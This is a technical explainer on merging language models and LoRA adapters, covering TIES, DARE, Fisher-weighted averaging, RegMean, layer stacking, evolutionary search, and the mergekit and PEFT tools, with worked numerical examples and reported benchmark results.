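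SLERP differs more from linear averaging when it combines task vectors, which are often nearly perpendicular. At the midpoint between two perpendicular task vectors of equal length, SLERP gives each a coefficient of 0.71, while linear averaging gives each 0.5. But task arithmetic with a scale of 0.71 produces the same model as SLERP in this case.

The formula handles only two models. For three or more, one can find the point on the sphere with the smallest weighted distance to all of them, measured along the surface. The current version of Arcee's *mergekit* includes methods of this kind.

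### TIES: trimming and electing signs

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, describe two ways in which averaging loses information. If one model needs a large change to a weight and the others barely changed it, the average dilutes the change. If two models changed a weight in opposite directions, the changes cancel. TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", tries to prevent both in three steps:

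1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the $k$ per cent of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect.** At each position, add up the remaining entries. The sign of the sum is the elected sign.
3. **Merge.** At each position, average the remaining entries that have the elected sign, and ignore the others and the zeros.

If $\hat\tau_i^p$ is the trimmed entry of model $i$ at position $p$, and $A^p$ is the set of models that agree with the elected sign, the last two steps are

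$$\gamma^p=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i\hat\tau_i^p\Big),\qquad \tau^p=\frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{i\in A^p}\hat\tau_i^p.$$

The merged model is $\theta_0+\lambda\tau$.

The table works through an example with three task vectors of four entries each, keeping the two largest entries of each vector.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
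| Task vector B | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Task vector C | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C after trimming | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of trimmed entries | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| TIES result | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Plain mean | 0.37 | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

In the fourth position, only C made a substantial change. TIES keeps it in full, while the plain mean cuts it to about a third.

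In the second position, B has 0.6 and C has −0.7. The negative total is larger by only 0.1, but the merged entry is the full −0.7, and B's change is discarded. The method therefore depends heavily on magnitude. If B had moved twice as far in the same direction, perhaps because of a higher learning rate, its entry and the merged entry would both be 1.2. A large entry doesn't always matter more to its model than a small one, so the method may discard the more important change.

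The TIES result in this example is also 2.8 times as long as the plain mean, so a comparison between them reflects both the larger step and the election of signs. Task arithmetic with a well-chosen scale is a fairer baseline.

Yadav and colleagues support the trimming step with tests on eleven tasks, in which models performed about as well with only the largest 20 per cent of their changes as with all of them. Sign conflicts remained after trimming, even between two models, and became more common as the number of models grew. Models trained on the same task also had conflicts, so some conflicts may come from differences between training runs rather than from tasks that need opposite changes.

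TIES can run without data by using a default recipe, which keeps the top 20 per cent of entries and sets $\lambda=1$. Users with validation data can tune both settings.

### DARE: dropping entries at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE ("drop and rescale"), a simpler way to thin out task vectors. DARE sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving entries by $1-p$. It does this separately for each source model. Another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES, then merges the results.

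With a drop rate of 90 per cent, an entry of 0.02 becomes 0.2 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. Its expected value is

$$0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0=0.02,$$

the same as before.

At a drop rate of 90 per cent, the random error in each entry has a standard deviation three times the entry's size. These errors average to zero, and they partly cancel because each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of entries. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and each adds the same amount, $c$, to the change in an output. The total change is $4{,}096c$, while the standard deviation of the summed errors is only $3c\times\sqrt{4096}=192c$, less than 5 per cent of the total. At a drop rate of 99 per cent, it is about 16 per cent.

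Real contributions have different signs, so the error can be much larger relative to the total. The error may still do little harm if the fine-tuning update contributes little compared with the base weights. DARE should therefore work best on wide networks with small updates. Consistent with this, the 70-billion-parameter version of WizardMath, a mathematics model, still performed well after Yu and colleagues dropped 99 per cent of its task vector, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

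DARE failed on a task vector with large entries. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. When Yu and colleagues computed the task vector from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, dropping 10 per cent of the entries lowered the model's HumanEval score from 63.4 to zero. The entries are often larger than 0.01 when measured from Llama 2, but usually below 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama. Dropping 10 per cent of entries of size 0.01 adds a random error of about 0.0033 to each weight, while dropping 90 per cent of entries of size 0.0002 adds only 0.0006. Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE works when entries stay within about 0.002.

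The rescaling only makes sense with random dropping. Removing the smallest 70 per cent of entries from a 7-billion-parameter model's update gave a GSM8K score of 46.7, but also rescaling the remaining entries lowered the score to 0.4. The largest entries already make up most of the update, so multiplying them by 3.3 makes the update far too large. TIES keeps the largest entries and doesn't rescale them in this way.

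Yu and colleagues suggest that DARE reduces interference between models. At a drop rate of 90 per cent, only 1 per cent of positions keep the entries of both models. But if task arithmetic then adds the vectors, the expected value of every merged weight is the same as without DARE. For example, entries of 0.02 and −0.02 still add up to zero on average. Any benefit must come from how the network responds to the noise or from a favourable random draw, so it is worth trying several random seeds. With TIES, DARE can change the expected result, because electing a sign is not a linear operation.

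### Fisher-weighted averaging

TIES treats a large change as an important one. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, instead estimate how much a model's predictions depend on each weight. The estimate is the Fisher information,

$$F_i^{(j)}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb E_{y}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_i(y\mid x_n)}{\partial\theta^{(j)}}\right)^2\right],$$

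where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are examples from the training data of model $i$, and $y$ is an answer drawn from the model's own predictions. If a small change to weight $j$ would strongly change these predictions, $F_i^{(j)}$ is large. The merged weight is

$$\theta^{(j)}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_iF_i^{(j)}\theta_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i\lambda_iF_i^{(j)}}.$$

For example, suppose a weight is 0.2 in one model, with Fisher information 9, and 0.6 in another, with Fisher information 1. With equal $\lambda_i$, the merged weight is $(9\times0.2+1\times0.6)/10=0.24$, while the plain average is 0.4.

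Matena and Raffel derive the formula by treating each trained model as evidence about which weights are good. They represent this evidence as a bell curve centred on each weight's trained value, with a narrower curve where the Fisher information is higher. The merged weights are those with the highest joint probability under all the curves. If all the curves have the same width, the merged weights are the plain average.

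Fisher merging relies on strong simplifications. It keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and ignores how weights work together, because the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model. The Fisher information also describes each model only near its current weights, which is why Matena and Raffel merge only models with the same starting weights. If two models both depend strongly on a weight but work best with different values, the formula gives a value in between, which may suit neither.

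Some weights have almost no Fisher information in any of the models, so the formula divides by nearly zero. For these weights, Matena and Raffel use the value from one chosen model. The choice made little difference, probably because such weights barely affect the output.

Computing the Fisher information takes about as much compute as training on the same number of examples. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids this computation by reusing the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps during training. Merging with these averages worked considerably better than merging with the ordinary Fisher information, though it could do worse if training had stopped early. It also requires access to the averages, which a released checkpoint may not include.

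*Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) also got better results from the "empirical Fisher", which takes less compute and uses the correct answers in the training data instead of answers drawn from the model. The probabilistic argument gives no reason to expect these substitutes to do better, so it probably explains only part of why the weighting works.

### RegMean: matching each layer's outputs

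Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, choose the merged weights so that each layer's outputs stay close to those of the source models. Let $X_i$ be a table with one row for each input that a layer receives when model $i$ processes its own training data. Let $W_i$ be the layer's weight matrix in that model, written with one row per input number. The method, RegMean, looks for the matrix $W$ that minimizes

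$$\sum_i\lVert X_iW-X_iW_i\rVert^2.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_iG_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_iG_iW_i,\qquad G_i=X_i^\top X_i.$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. The first model has weights $(2,5)$, and only the first input is nonzero in its data. The second has weights $(7,3)$, and only the second input is nonzero in its data. The plain average, $(4.5,\,4)$, changes both models' outputs on their own data. RegMean gives $(2,3)$, which reproduces those outputs exactly, because the 5 and the 7 never affected them.

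Fisher-weighted averaging would give the same answer here, since a weight that receives no input has a gradient of zero. The two methods differ when inputs tend to occur together, because the off-diagonal entries of $G_i$ record this and a diagonal Fisher matrix omits it.

Jin and colleagues compute $G_i$ for every linear layer from at most 1,000 batches of training data. This takes less computation than the Fisher information because it requires only forward passes, without gradients. They then multiply the off-diagonal entries of $G_i$ by 0.9, or by 0.1 for one T5 model, because the exact solution produced broken models with some architectures. They solve each linear layer separately and take the plain average of all other weights, such as biases.

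The method is "dataless" only for the person who does the merging. Someone still has to run each source model on its data and share the matrices $G_i$, which together are about as large as the model. This lets organizations combine models without handing over their training data, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. If $X_i$ has a single row, $G_i$ reveals that row except for its sign, so any protection comes from adding up many rows.

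RegMean solves each layer separately, assuming that the layer will receive the inputs recorded in the source models. However, merging changes the earlier layers that produce those inputs. *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (2024) also notes that the scale of $G_i$ varies substantially between models, so a model with large inputs can have too much influence on the result.

### What each method needs

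| Method | Uses the base model's weights? | Uses data? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | No | Only to choose shares or models |
| Task arithmetic | Yes | Only to tune the scales |
| SLERP | Only when it combines task vectors | Only to tune $t$ |
| TIES | Yes | Only to tune $k$ and $\lambda$ |
| DARE | Yes | Only to tune the drop rate |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | No | Yes, for gradients |
| RegMean | No | Yes, for layer inputs |

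All seven methods work best on models that share a base, even the methods that never use the base weights in the calculation. Methods that subtract the base weights also require the user to identify the base correctly, as the WizardCoder example shows.

### Stacking layers from different models

Another approach, which users call "frankenmerging", leaves the weights unchanged and builds a new network from whole layers of different models. For example, one could take the first 24 blocks of one 32-block model and follow them with the last 24 blocks of another. The new network has 48 blocks, so it needs about one and a half times as much memory and computation as either source model.

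This can work because each Transformer block adds its output to a running list of numbers and passes the list on. A block can therefore accept a list of the same length from another model. The models don't need to share a base, but the block may receive inputs unlike any it was trained on.

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) note in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* that even swapping two neighbouring layers within one language model lowers its performance. To reduce the mismatch between layers, they multiply the numbers passed from layer $i$ to layer $j$ by an adjustable factor $W_{ij}$. Removing these factors from their finished model lowered its performance by more than 20 per cent.

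Choosing the layers is also difficult because there are so many possible sequences. If each of 60 steps can use any of 64 layers or be skipped, there are $65^{60}$, or about $10^{109}$. Akiba and colleagues reduced the number by listing all 64 layers in order, repeating the list three times and giving each of the 192 places an on-off switch. That still leaves about $6\times10^{57}$ combinations, far too many to test.

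### Searching for settings by evolution

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES to choose layers and the settings of a weight merge. CMA-ES draws a group of candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each one, and moves the distribution towards the best. It also adjusts the distribution's width and shape according to which directions improve the scores. It doesn't compute gradients, so it can optimize scores such as the share of correct answers.

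For the weight merge, the team combined a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, all based on the open model Mistral-7B. They applied DARE followed by TIES. Each model had two settings, its weight in the merge and the share of its task vector to keep, so the search covered only six numbers. The team tested 1,000 candidates on 1,069 school mathematics problems translated into Japanese, which required more than a million answers.

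The best candidate scored 52.0 per cent on 250 separate problems, compared with 35.2 for the same merging method with settings from a popular guide and 30.0 for the best source model. The source models scored at most 43.2 after fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems. An answer counted as correct only if its reasoning was in Japanese, so part of the gain over the mathematics models may come from answering in the right language.

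The team then added the merged model to the pool and searched for a way to stack its layers with those of the Japanese model, which raised the score to 55.2. With 250 problems, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. This last gain could therefore be chance, but the gap between 35.2 and 52.0 is too large to be explained that way.

The search chose weights for the three models that added up to nearly 2, so the merged model went beyond an average of its sources. The search also kept a larger share of the Japanese model's task vector than of the other two. That model came from continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens, which makes large changes to the parameters, and DARE works poorly on large changes.

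Evolutionary search needs no gradient training, but it does need test examples and a lot of computation. It chooses settings by their score, so behaviour the score doesn't measure, such as refusing harmful requests, can change unnoticed. Akiba and colleagues saw no notable improvement when they gave groups of layers their own settings, and they attributed this to limited data. Later work has concentrated on reducing the computation required, and *Model Merging* (2026) presents a way to search with much less.

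### Ideas from 2025 and 2026

Many newer methods change one step of an existing formula. Among those in Arcee's toolkit, DELLA takes an entry's size into account when dropping entries, and Model Breadcrumbs removes the largest changes as well as the smallest. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are more distinctive.

*SimMerge* (2026) predicts which merging formula will work for two models. It measures how similar the models are and uses a learned rule to choose between linear averaging, SLERP and a version of TIES. If the rule is reliable on new models, the user can avoid building and testing every candidate merge.

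Another approach is to find the few weights that each task needs. According to Song and Zheng, Localize-and-Stitch (2025) identifies about 1 per cent of the weights for each task and copies only those into the base model. If two sets were unrelated, they would overlap at only 0.01 per cent of positions, so the models would rarely overwrite each other's weights. But related tasks may well need some of the same weights, and the method still has to find the right ones. Song and Zheng also describe activation-informed merging (2025), which uses activations, the values a network computes as it runs, to decide which weights to protect.

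*Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) treats layers differently in order to separate the skill a model learned from its general ability to follow instructions. Fine-tuned chat models usually have both, so adding several of their task vectors can add the instruction-following part several times.

Other work changes the training instead of the merge. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) trains only selected weights so that the resulting task vectors interfere less when added together. This can prevent conflicts that no merging formula could fully repair, but it doesn't help someone merging models that are already trained.

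## What changes when the models to be merged are LoRA adapters?

A LoRA adapter fits any of the merging formulas once the user multiplies its two matrices, $A$ and $B$, in each layer, because the scaled product is the adapter's task vector for that layer. Averaging these products gives a different model from averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. Separate averaging is appealing because adapter files already store $A$ and $B$ separately, the matrices are small, and the result is another adapter of the same size.

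### Averaging factors and averaging updates

Take two adapters and leave out the scaling factor. The average of their updates is

$$\tfrac12(B_1A_1+B_2A_2).$$

Averaging the factors first and then multiplying gives

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}=\tfrac14(B_1A_1+B_1A_2+B_2A_1+B_2A_2).$$

Each adapter's own update now has half the weight it should have, and the merged update also contains two cross terms, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, that neither model learned. The matrix $A_2$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and only $B_2$ received those numbers in training. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (Stoica et al., 2024) points out that they are not guaranteed to be suitable inputs for $B_1$.

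For example, let $B_1$ be the column $(1,0)$ and $A_1$ the row $(1,0)$, and let the second adapter have $(0,1)$ for both. The average update and the product of the averages are

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1,0)$, the first adapter adds $(1,0)$ to the layer's output and the second adds nothing. The average update adds $(0.5,0)$. The averaged factors add $(0.25,0.25)$, so half of the change is in the second coordinate, which neither adapter changes for this input. For the input $(1,-1)$, the averaged factors add nothing.

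With $n$ adapters there are $n^2$ products, and only $n$ of them multiply a $B$ and an $A$ from the same adapter. The two methods agree if all the adapters have the same $A$, for instance because their developers froze it at shared random values and trained only $B$.

A second problem is that different pairs of $A$ and $B$ can have the same product. For example, $(-B)(-A)=BA$, so two adapters can behave identically even though every number in one has the opposite sign in the other. Averaging their factors gives zero, so the merged adapter does nothing. Averaging their products gives $BA$, the update that both adapters make.

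### Joining and compressing adapters

There is an exact way to write a weighted sum of updates as one adapter. The user places the $B$ matrices side by side and stacks the $A$ matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}w_1B_1&w_2B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{pmatrix}=w_1B_1A_1+w_2B_2A_2.$$

The joined adapter has a rank of up to $r_1+r_2$, and the original adapters can have different ranks. If their scaling factors differ, the user has to multiply each factor into its adapter's $B$ before joining the adapters.

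Joining 20 adapters of rank 16 gives a rank of up to 320. The higher rank doesn't matter if the user then folds the result into the base weights, but otherwise the adapter is slower to serve and takes more compute to train further. The usual remedy is to compute the singular value decomposition of the merged update and keep only the components with the $r$ largest singular values, which gives the closest rank-$r$ matrix in Frobenius norm.

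The closest matrix may still behave badly. In the example above, the average update has two directions of equal strength, one from each adapter. If the first adapter were slightly stronger, compressing to rank 1 would keep its direction and delete the second adapter.

*Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when the merged update is compressed to rank 16, using eight rank-16 adapters for a CLIP image model. Its scores are normalized accuracy, the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of what each adapter achieves on its own task. With the merging method Iso-C, the score fell from 75.9 to 65.7 after compression. Iso-C makes the directions of the merged update equally strong, so there are no weak ones to drop. With TIES, the score fell only 2.4 points, from 67.7 to 65.3. Adapters with small updates tended to lose the most.

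The team's method chooses the directions before merging. It rescales the updates so that large ones do not dominate, then finds the $r$ input directions and $r$ output directions that best reconstruct all the updates together. It expresses each original update as an $r\times r$ matrix in these directions and merges the matrices with TIES or another method. Multiplying the merged matrix by the shared directions gives an adapter of rank $r$, with no further compression. With DARE and TIES, this scored 70.7 on the image tasks, compared with 65.9 for the same merge compressed afterwards. The method cannot help when the adapters need entirely different directions, as in the two-by-two example, where no rank-1 adapter can represent both updates.

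### Do adapters merge less well than full models?

Stoica and colleagues cite a finding by Tang and colleagues (2024) that standard merging methods struggle with LoRA models. To find out why, Stoica's team compared what different models' updates add to each attention layer's output on the same images. They used centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that is close to 1 when two sets of outputs have the same structure. Updates from full fine-tuning were very similar across tasks, but LoRA updates were much less so. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the team used the adapters' outputs alone for LoRA but subtracted the base model's outputs for the fully fine-tuned models, which leaves in any changes passed on from earlier layers.

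Their method, KnOTS, puts the updates into shared coordinates before merging. It places them side by side and decomposes them together:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta W_1&\cdots&\Delta W_n\end{pmatrix}=U\Sigma\begin{pmatrix}V_1^\top&\cdots&V_n^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $U$ are output directions that all the adapters share, $\Sigma$ holds their strengths, and $V_i$ describes how adapter $i$ maps its input to those directions. KnOTS merges the $V_i$ matrices and multiplies the result by $U\Sigma$. If the merge is a plain weighted sum, the result is the same as ordinary task arithmetic, so KnOTS can only help methods with a nonlinear step, such as electing signs. The table gives normalized accuracy in per cent.

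| Method | CLIP, eight image tasks | Llama 3 8B, six language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 63.7 | 90.2 |
| TIES | 63.7 | 90.0 |
| TIES with KnOTS | 68.0 | 92.9 |
| DARE and TIES | 63.7 | 90.9 |
| DARE and TIES with KnOTS | 63.9 | 91.1 |

The language tasks all ask whether one sentence follows from another, which probably makes their adapters easier to combine.

On the image tasks, normalized accuracy makes the merges look better than they are. Converting the published figures back to ordinary accuracy gives about 51 per cent for task arithmetic and 55 per cent for TIES with KnOTS. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured 48.4 per cent for the same kind of CLIP model without fine-tuning, and 71.4 per cent after adding fully fine-tuned task vectors for the same eight tasks. The training set-ups differed, but the large gap between the two kinds of merge supports the view that adapters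 merge less well than fully fine-tuned models.

Whether KnOTS closes much of the gap is less certain. He, Ding and colleagues used the same published adapters and found that KnOTS raised TIES only from 63.9 to 64.4 on the image tasks before compression. The gain on the language tasks was larger, from 90.7 to 92.9. Differences in tuning might explain the discrepancy.

Low rank may be only part of the problem. When Stoica and colleagues varied the rank of the image adapters, KnOTS improved TIES by 6 points at rank 4 and still improved it by 4 points at rank 768, where the rank no longer limits the update.

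Researchers often test newer methods on the KnOTS adapters. *CT-Merging* (2026) keeps both shared and task-specific directions, gives each task a single scale, and reports the best average in 10 of 11 settings. *PACT* (2026) finds each adapter's input directions from $A$ alone, which avoids decomposing the full update, and reports that one variant beat every method it was compared with. Other work changes how adapters are trained. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) trained Llama 2 7B adapters with a progressive strategy designed to make them easier to combine, and average accuracy after linear merging rose from 47.2 to 58.5 per cent.

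A better merging formula may not be enough if the adapters are unsuited to being combined. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) trained one adapter per document and merged the five most relevant to each question. It compared averaging, joining, TIES and DARE, and attributed the poor results to combining independently trained adapters rather than to any particular formula.

### Learning how much of each adapter to use

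The methods described so far try to preserve performance on every adapter's task. *LoraHub* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead combines existing adapters to handle a new task with only five examples. It draws 20 adapters at random from a collection trained on nearly 200 tasks, then uses CMA-ES, the evolutionary search described earlier, to choose a weight for each.

LoraHub takes weighted sums of the factors of 20 adapters before multiplying them, so 380 of the 400 resulting products are cross terms, which pair factors from different adapters. Each adapter's own product has the weight $w_i^2$, which is never negative. The search can choose a negative $w_i$, but this only changes the signs of cross terms and cannot subtract what the adapter learned.

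LoraHub still improved the model. On 27 difficult reasoning tasks, Google's FLAN-T5-large averaged 27.0 per cent without examples and 34.7 per cent with LoraHub. Putting the five examples in the prompt raised the average to 37.3 per cent, and training a new adapter on them raised it to 37.7 per cent. LoraHub scored lower than both alternatives, but it needed shorter prompts than the first and much less memory than the second, about 5 GB instead of 34 GB. About 70 per cent of LoraHub's improvement came from three tasks on which the original model scored between 0 and 7 per cent, well below guessing, so some of the gain probably came from learning the answer format.

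*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines the updates, which avoids cross terms. Its method, CAT, freezes two trained adapters and learns a weight for each one in every layer, using a small sample of both adapters' training data. The researchers tested it on problems that need two skills, such as those in GSM-Hard, where a model has to understand a word problem and write a program that does the difficult arithmetic.

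| Llama 7B with | GSM-Hard, per cent correct |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 5.9 |
| Code adapter | 8.0 |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2 |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8 |
| Both adapters, merged with CAT | 21.1 |

The two single adapters added 2.1 and 8.3 points. If neither made the model fail on problems it could already solve, the problems solved with at least one of them would make up at most 16.3 per cent of the total, so the merged model must have solved some that neither could solve alone. Its lead over training on both datasets is less certain, because with 1,319 problems each score has a standard error of about 1 point. Every merging method did worse than training on the mixed data when there were three adapters, each trained on a different prompt format.

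CAT also beat TIES and DARE, but this comparison cannot show how much damage cross terms do, because TIES and DARE differed from CAT in other ways too, such as using the same weights in every layer. Prabhakar and colleagues applied TIES and DARE to the factors, whereas Stoica and colleagues applied them to the full updates, so anyone comparing published TIES scores on adapters needs to know which version each paper used.

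These experiments all used adapters that researchers had trained for the purpose. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) instead collected 958 adapters that users had published for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tried to reuse them on 62 tasks, with 100 examples per task. The model averaged 46.7 per cent without an adapter. LoraHub raised this to 56.3, and the team's own method, which learns separate weights for each matrix, raised it to 65.2. Training a new adapter on the same 100 examples gave 65.7.

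Adding the new adapter to the pool raised the score of the team's method to 67.5 per cent. But the method still scored 67.2 when they replaced the 30 public adapters with random numbers of similar size, so most of the small gain over the new adapter alone did not come from what the public adapters had learned. Liu and colleagues suggest that merging acted as regularization, reducing overfitting. The public adapters did transfer useful knowledge when the pool included some trained on closely related tasks, but this benefit disappeared as the team removed the most relevant ones.

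### Merging adapters or selecting one

The alternative to merging is to keep the adapters separate and select one for each request, which serving systems such as S-LoRA make efficient. If the right adapter is selected, the user gets exactly the model that its developer trained and tested. He, Ding and colleagues warn that merging adapters makes it harder to trace a bad answer to its source and to audit the model for safety.

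Choosing the right adapter can be difficult. Stoica and colleagues pooled the images and labels from their eight tasks and did not specify which task each image came from. Running all eight adapters and taking the most confident answer gave the correct label for 40.7 per cent of images, compared with 46.8 per cent for the KnOTS merge. The team suggests that some adapters give confident but wrong answers for images unlike those they were trained on. A separate classifier that first identifies the task might do better than this crude rule. In the LoraHub experiments, selecting the adapter with the lowest error on the five examples scored 31.7 per cent, 3 points less than merging.

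Some systems select adapters separately for each token and layer. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one such method, Arrow, scored 47.1 per cent when selecting from the public adapters, barely better than using no adapter. Adding the newly trained adapter to the pool raised the score to 61.3 per cent, which was lower than that adapter's score alone.

Selection is therefore the safer choice when requests fall into clearly separate tasks. Merging is more useful when one request needs several skills, as in GSM-Hard, where neither single adapter performed nearly as well as the merged model.

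### Adapters trained on different bases

An adapter is a change to one particular set of weights. Suppose it was trained on a base $W_b$ and someone adds it to another base, $W_a$. The result is

$$W_a+BA=(W_b+BA)-(W_b-W_a),$$

which is the intended model minus the whole difference between the bases. If $W_b$ is an Instruct model and $W_a$ is its pretrained version, that difference includes the instruction tuning and safety training. The matrices have the same shapes, so the software may give no warning.

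Merging adapters from two such bases correctly requires measuring both changes from the same starting point. Relative to $W_a$, the second model's task vector is $(W_b-W_a)+BA$. This sum usually has a high rank, so the merge no longer fits in a small adapter. Averaging it with another task vector would also halve the difference between the bases, including any safety training that difference contains. PiSSA adapters need a similar correction even when the original base is the same, because they are trained on top of a modified copy of that base.

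An adapter trained on a 4-bit quantised base, as in QLoRA, can learn to correct for the base's rounding error, which complicates merging. If two adapters have learned the same correction, adding them at full strength applies it twice. Averaging them applies it once, which is right for the 4-bit base but not for the original 16-bit one. Averaging one adapter trained on the 4-bit base with one trained on the 16-bit base leaves half of the correction, which is wrong for both bases.

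This effect is probably much smaller than the effect of confusing a pretrained model with its Instruct version, because the rounding error is small and a low-rank correction can cancel only part of it. Liu and colleagues allowed adapters from quantised versions of Llama into their pool alongside the others, so their results do not isolate the effect of quantisation.

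## Which tools carry out merges, and who uses them?

Software can merge models with a short settings file or a single function call. Mergekit, a program from 2023 maintained by the company Arcee, is widely used to merge whole language models. Hugging Face's PEFT library combines LoRA adapters, and research suites such as FusionBench compare merging methods on a fixed set of models.

### A merge in mergekit

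The user describes the merge in YAML, a plain text format for settings. The following file merges a medical model and a chat model that share a base:

```yaml
merge_method: task_arithmetic
base_model: example/pretrained-7b
models:
  - model: example/medical-7b
    parameters:
      weight: 0.8
  - model: example/chat-7b
    parameters:
      weight: 0.8
dtype: bfloat16
```

The first line selects the formula. The second names the base model, whose weights mergekit subtracts from each fine-tuned model's weights to get the task vectors. Each `weight` scales one task vector, and `dtype` sets the number format, here 16 bits. One command then runs the merge and writes a new checkpoint. To use TIES instead, the user changes the first line and adds a `density` for each model, the share of that model's task vector to keep.

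Settings can also vary within the network. The user can give a list of values instead of a single number to change a weight gradually from the first layer to the last, and can use filters to give attention and feed-forward matrices different weights. To stack layers from different models, the user replaces `models` with `slices` and specifies ranges of layers.

Loading all three 7-billion-parameter models at once would take 42 GB of memory. Most merging formulas treat each weight matrix separately, so Mergekit loads only the matrices for the current step. The largest matrix in Llama 2 7B, the table of token embeddings, has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns and takes 262 MB, so loading it from all three models takes less than 1 GB. According to *Arcee's MergeKit*, the program works out which steps depend on which others, then orders them to keep as little as possible in memory. Arcee says that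 a merge can run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, or with no graphics card.

*Arcee's MergeKit* also reports results for a merge of this kind, between Llama 2 7B's chat version and Meditron-7B, a medical model with the same base. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the chat model scored 35.9 per cent, Meditron 38.4 and their SLERP merge 39.2. On MMLU, they scored 46.4, 33.1 and 48.0 respectively. The paper states that every merge beat Meditron on the medical tests, but its table has one exception, a DARE and TIES merge that scored 36.4 on the licensing questions. The SLERP merge's lead over Meditron on those questions is small, but its MMLU score shows more clearly that it recovered the general knowledge Meditron lacked.

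### Different vocabularies and chat formats

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token. Two models with the same base can still have different tables if, for example, one developer added an end-of-message marker. Hugging Face's PEFT guide, *Model Merging*, warns that two developers may have put different markers in the same row. Averaging the tables row by row would then mix unrelated tokens.

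Mergekit first builds a shared vocabulary, by default the union of all the source vocabularies, and rearranges each model's table to match. If a model lacks a token, mergekit fills the gap with the base model's row. If the base lacks it too, mergekit uses the row from the only model that has the token, or the average of the rows if several models have it. It then applies the merging formula. If only one of two models has a token and there is no base, both tables end up with the same row for it, so averaging leaves that row unchanged.

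Chat models also use a template, a fixed layout that marks where each message starts and ends. Mergekit's "auto" setting picks the most common template among the source models. A source model's abilities or refusals may depend on a different template, so tests of the merged model should use the template its users will get.

### Adapters, stacked layers and mixtures

Mergekit can turn a fully fine-tuned model into a LoRA adapter. It subtracts the base weights and compresses the difference to a rank that the user can limit. If the original change had a high rank, the adapter only approximates it. Biderman and colleagues found such high-rank changes in full fine-tuning on code and mathematics.

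Mergekit's "passthrough" method stacks layers by copying them without changing their weights. *Arcee's MergeKit* names Goliath-120b as a popular model built this way. Stacking was also the first step in making SOLAR-10.7B and Yi-9B. Another script combines several models into a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. The script can set up the routing from example prompts or initialise it randomly for later training. Mergekit also supports evolutionary search, the approach behind Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model. It can also chain merges so that one uses the output of another.

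### Version and licence

In October 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software projects, listed version 0.1.5 as mergekit's latest release. Charles Goddard had made 249 of the 311 code changes it counted, so the project depends heavily on one person. Development also appears to have slowed, since only 32 of the changes dated from the past year.

Mergekit is licensed under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), version 3, which permits commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the library to release the changes under the same licence. For part of 2025, Arcee used the more restrictive Business Source License. Arcee AI explained in *Meet MergeKit v0.1* that large corporations and highly successful startups might need a commercial licence to use the program in production. Atkins (2025) announced the return to the LGPL on 31 October in *Mergekit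 Returns To Its Roots*. He wrote that the custom licence had slowed adoption because companies had to send it to their lawyers, even when their use was allowed.

### Combining adapters with PEFT

PEFT has a function, `add_weighted_adapter`, that combines adapters. The user loads the adapters onto one base model, gives each a weight and chooses a merging method. The result is an additional adapter, so the user can still switch back to the originals. Hugging Face notes that users can do this while running the model, without preparing a merged file beforehand.

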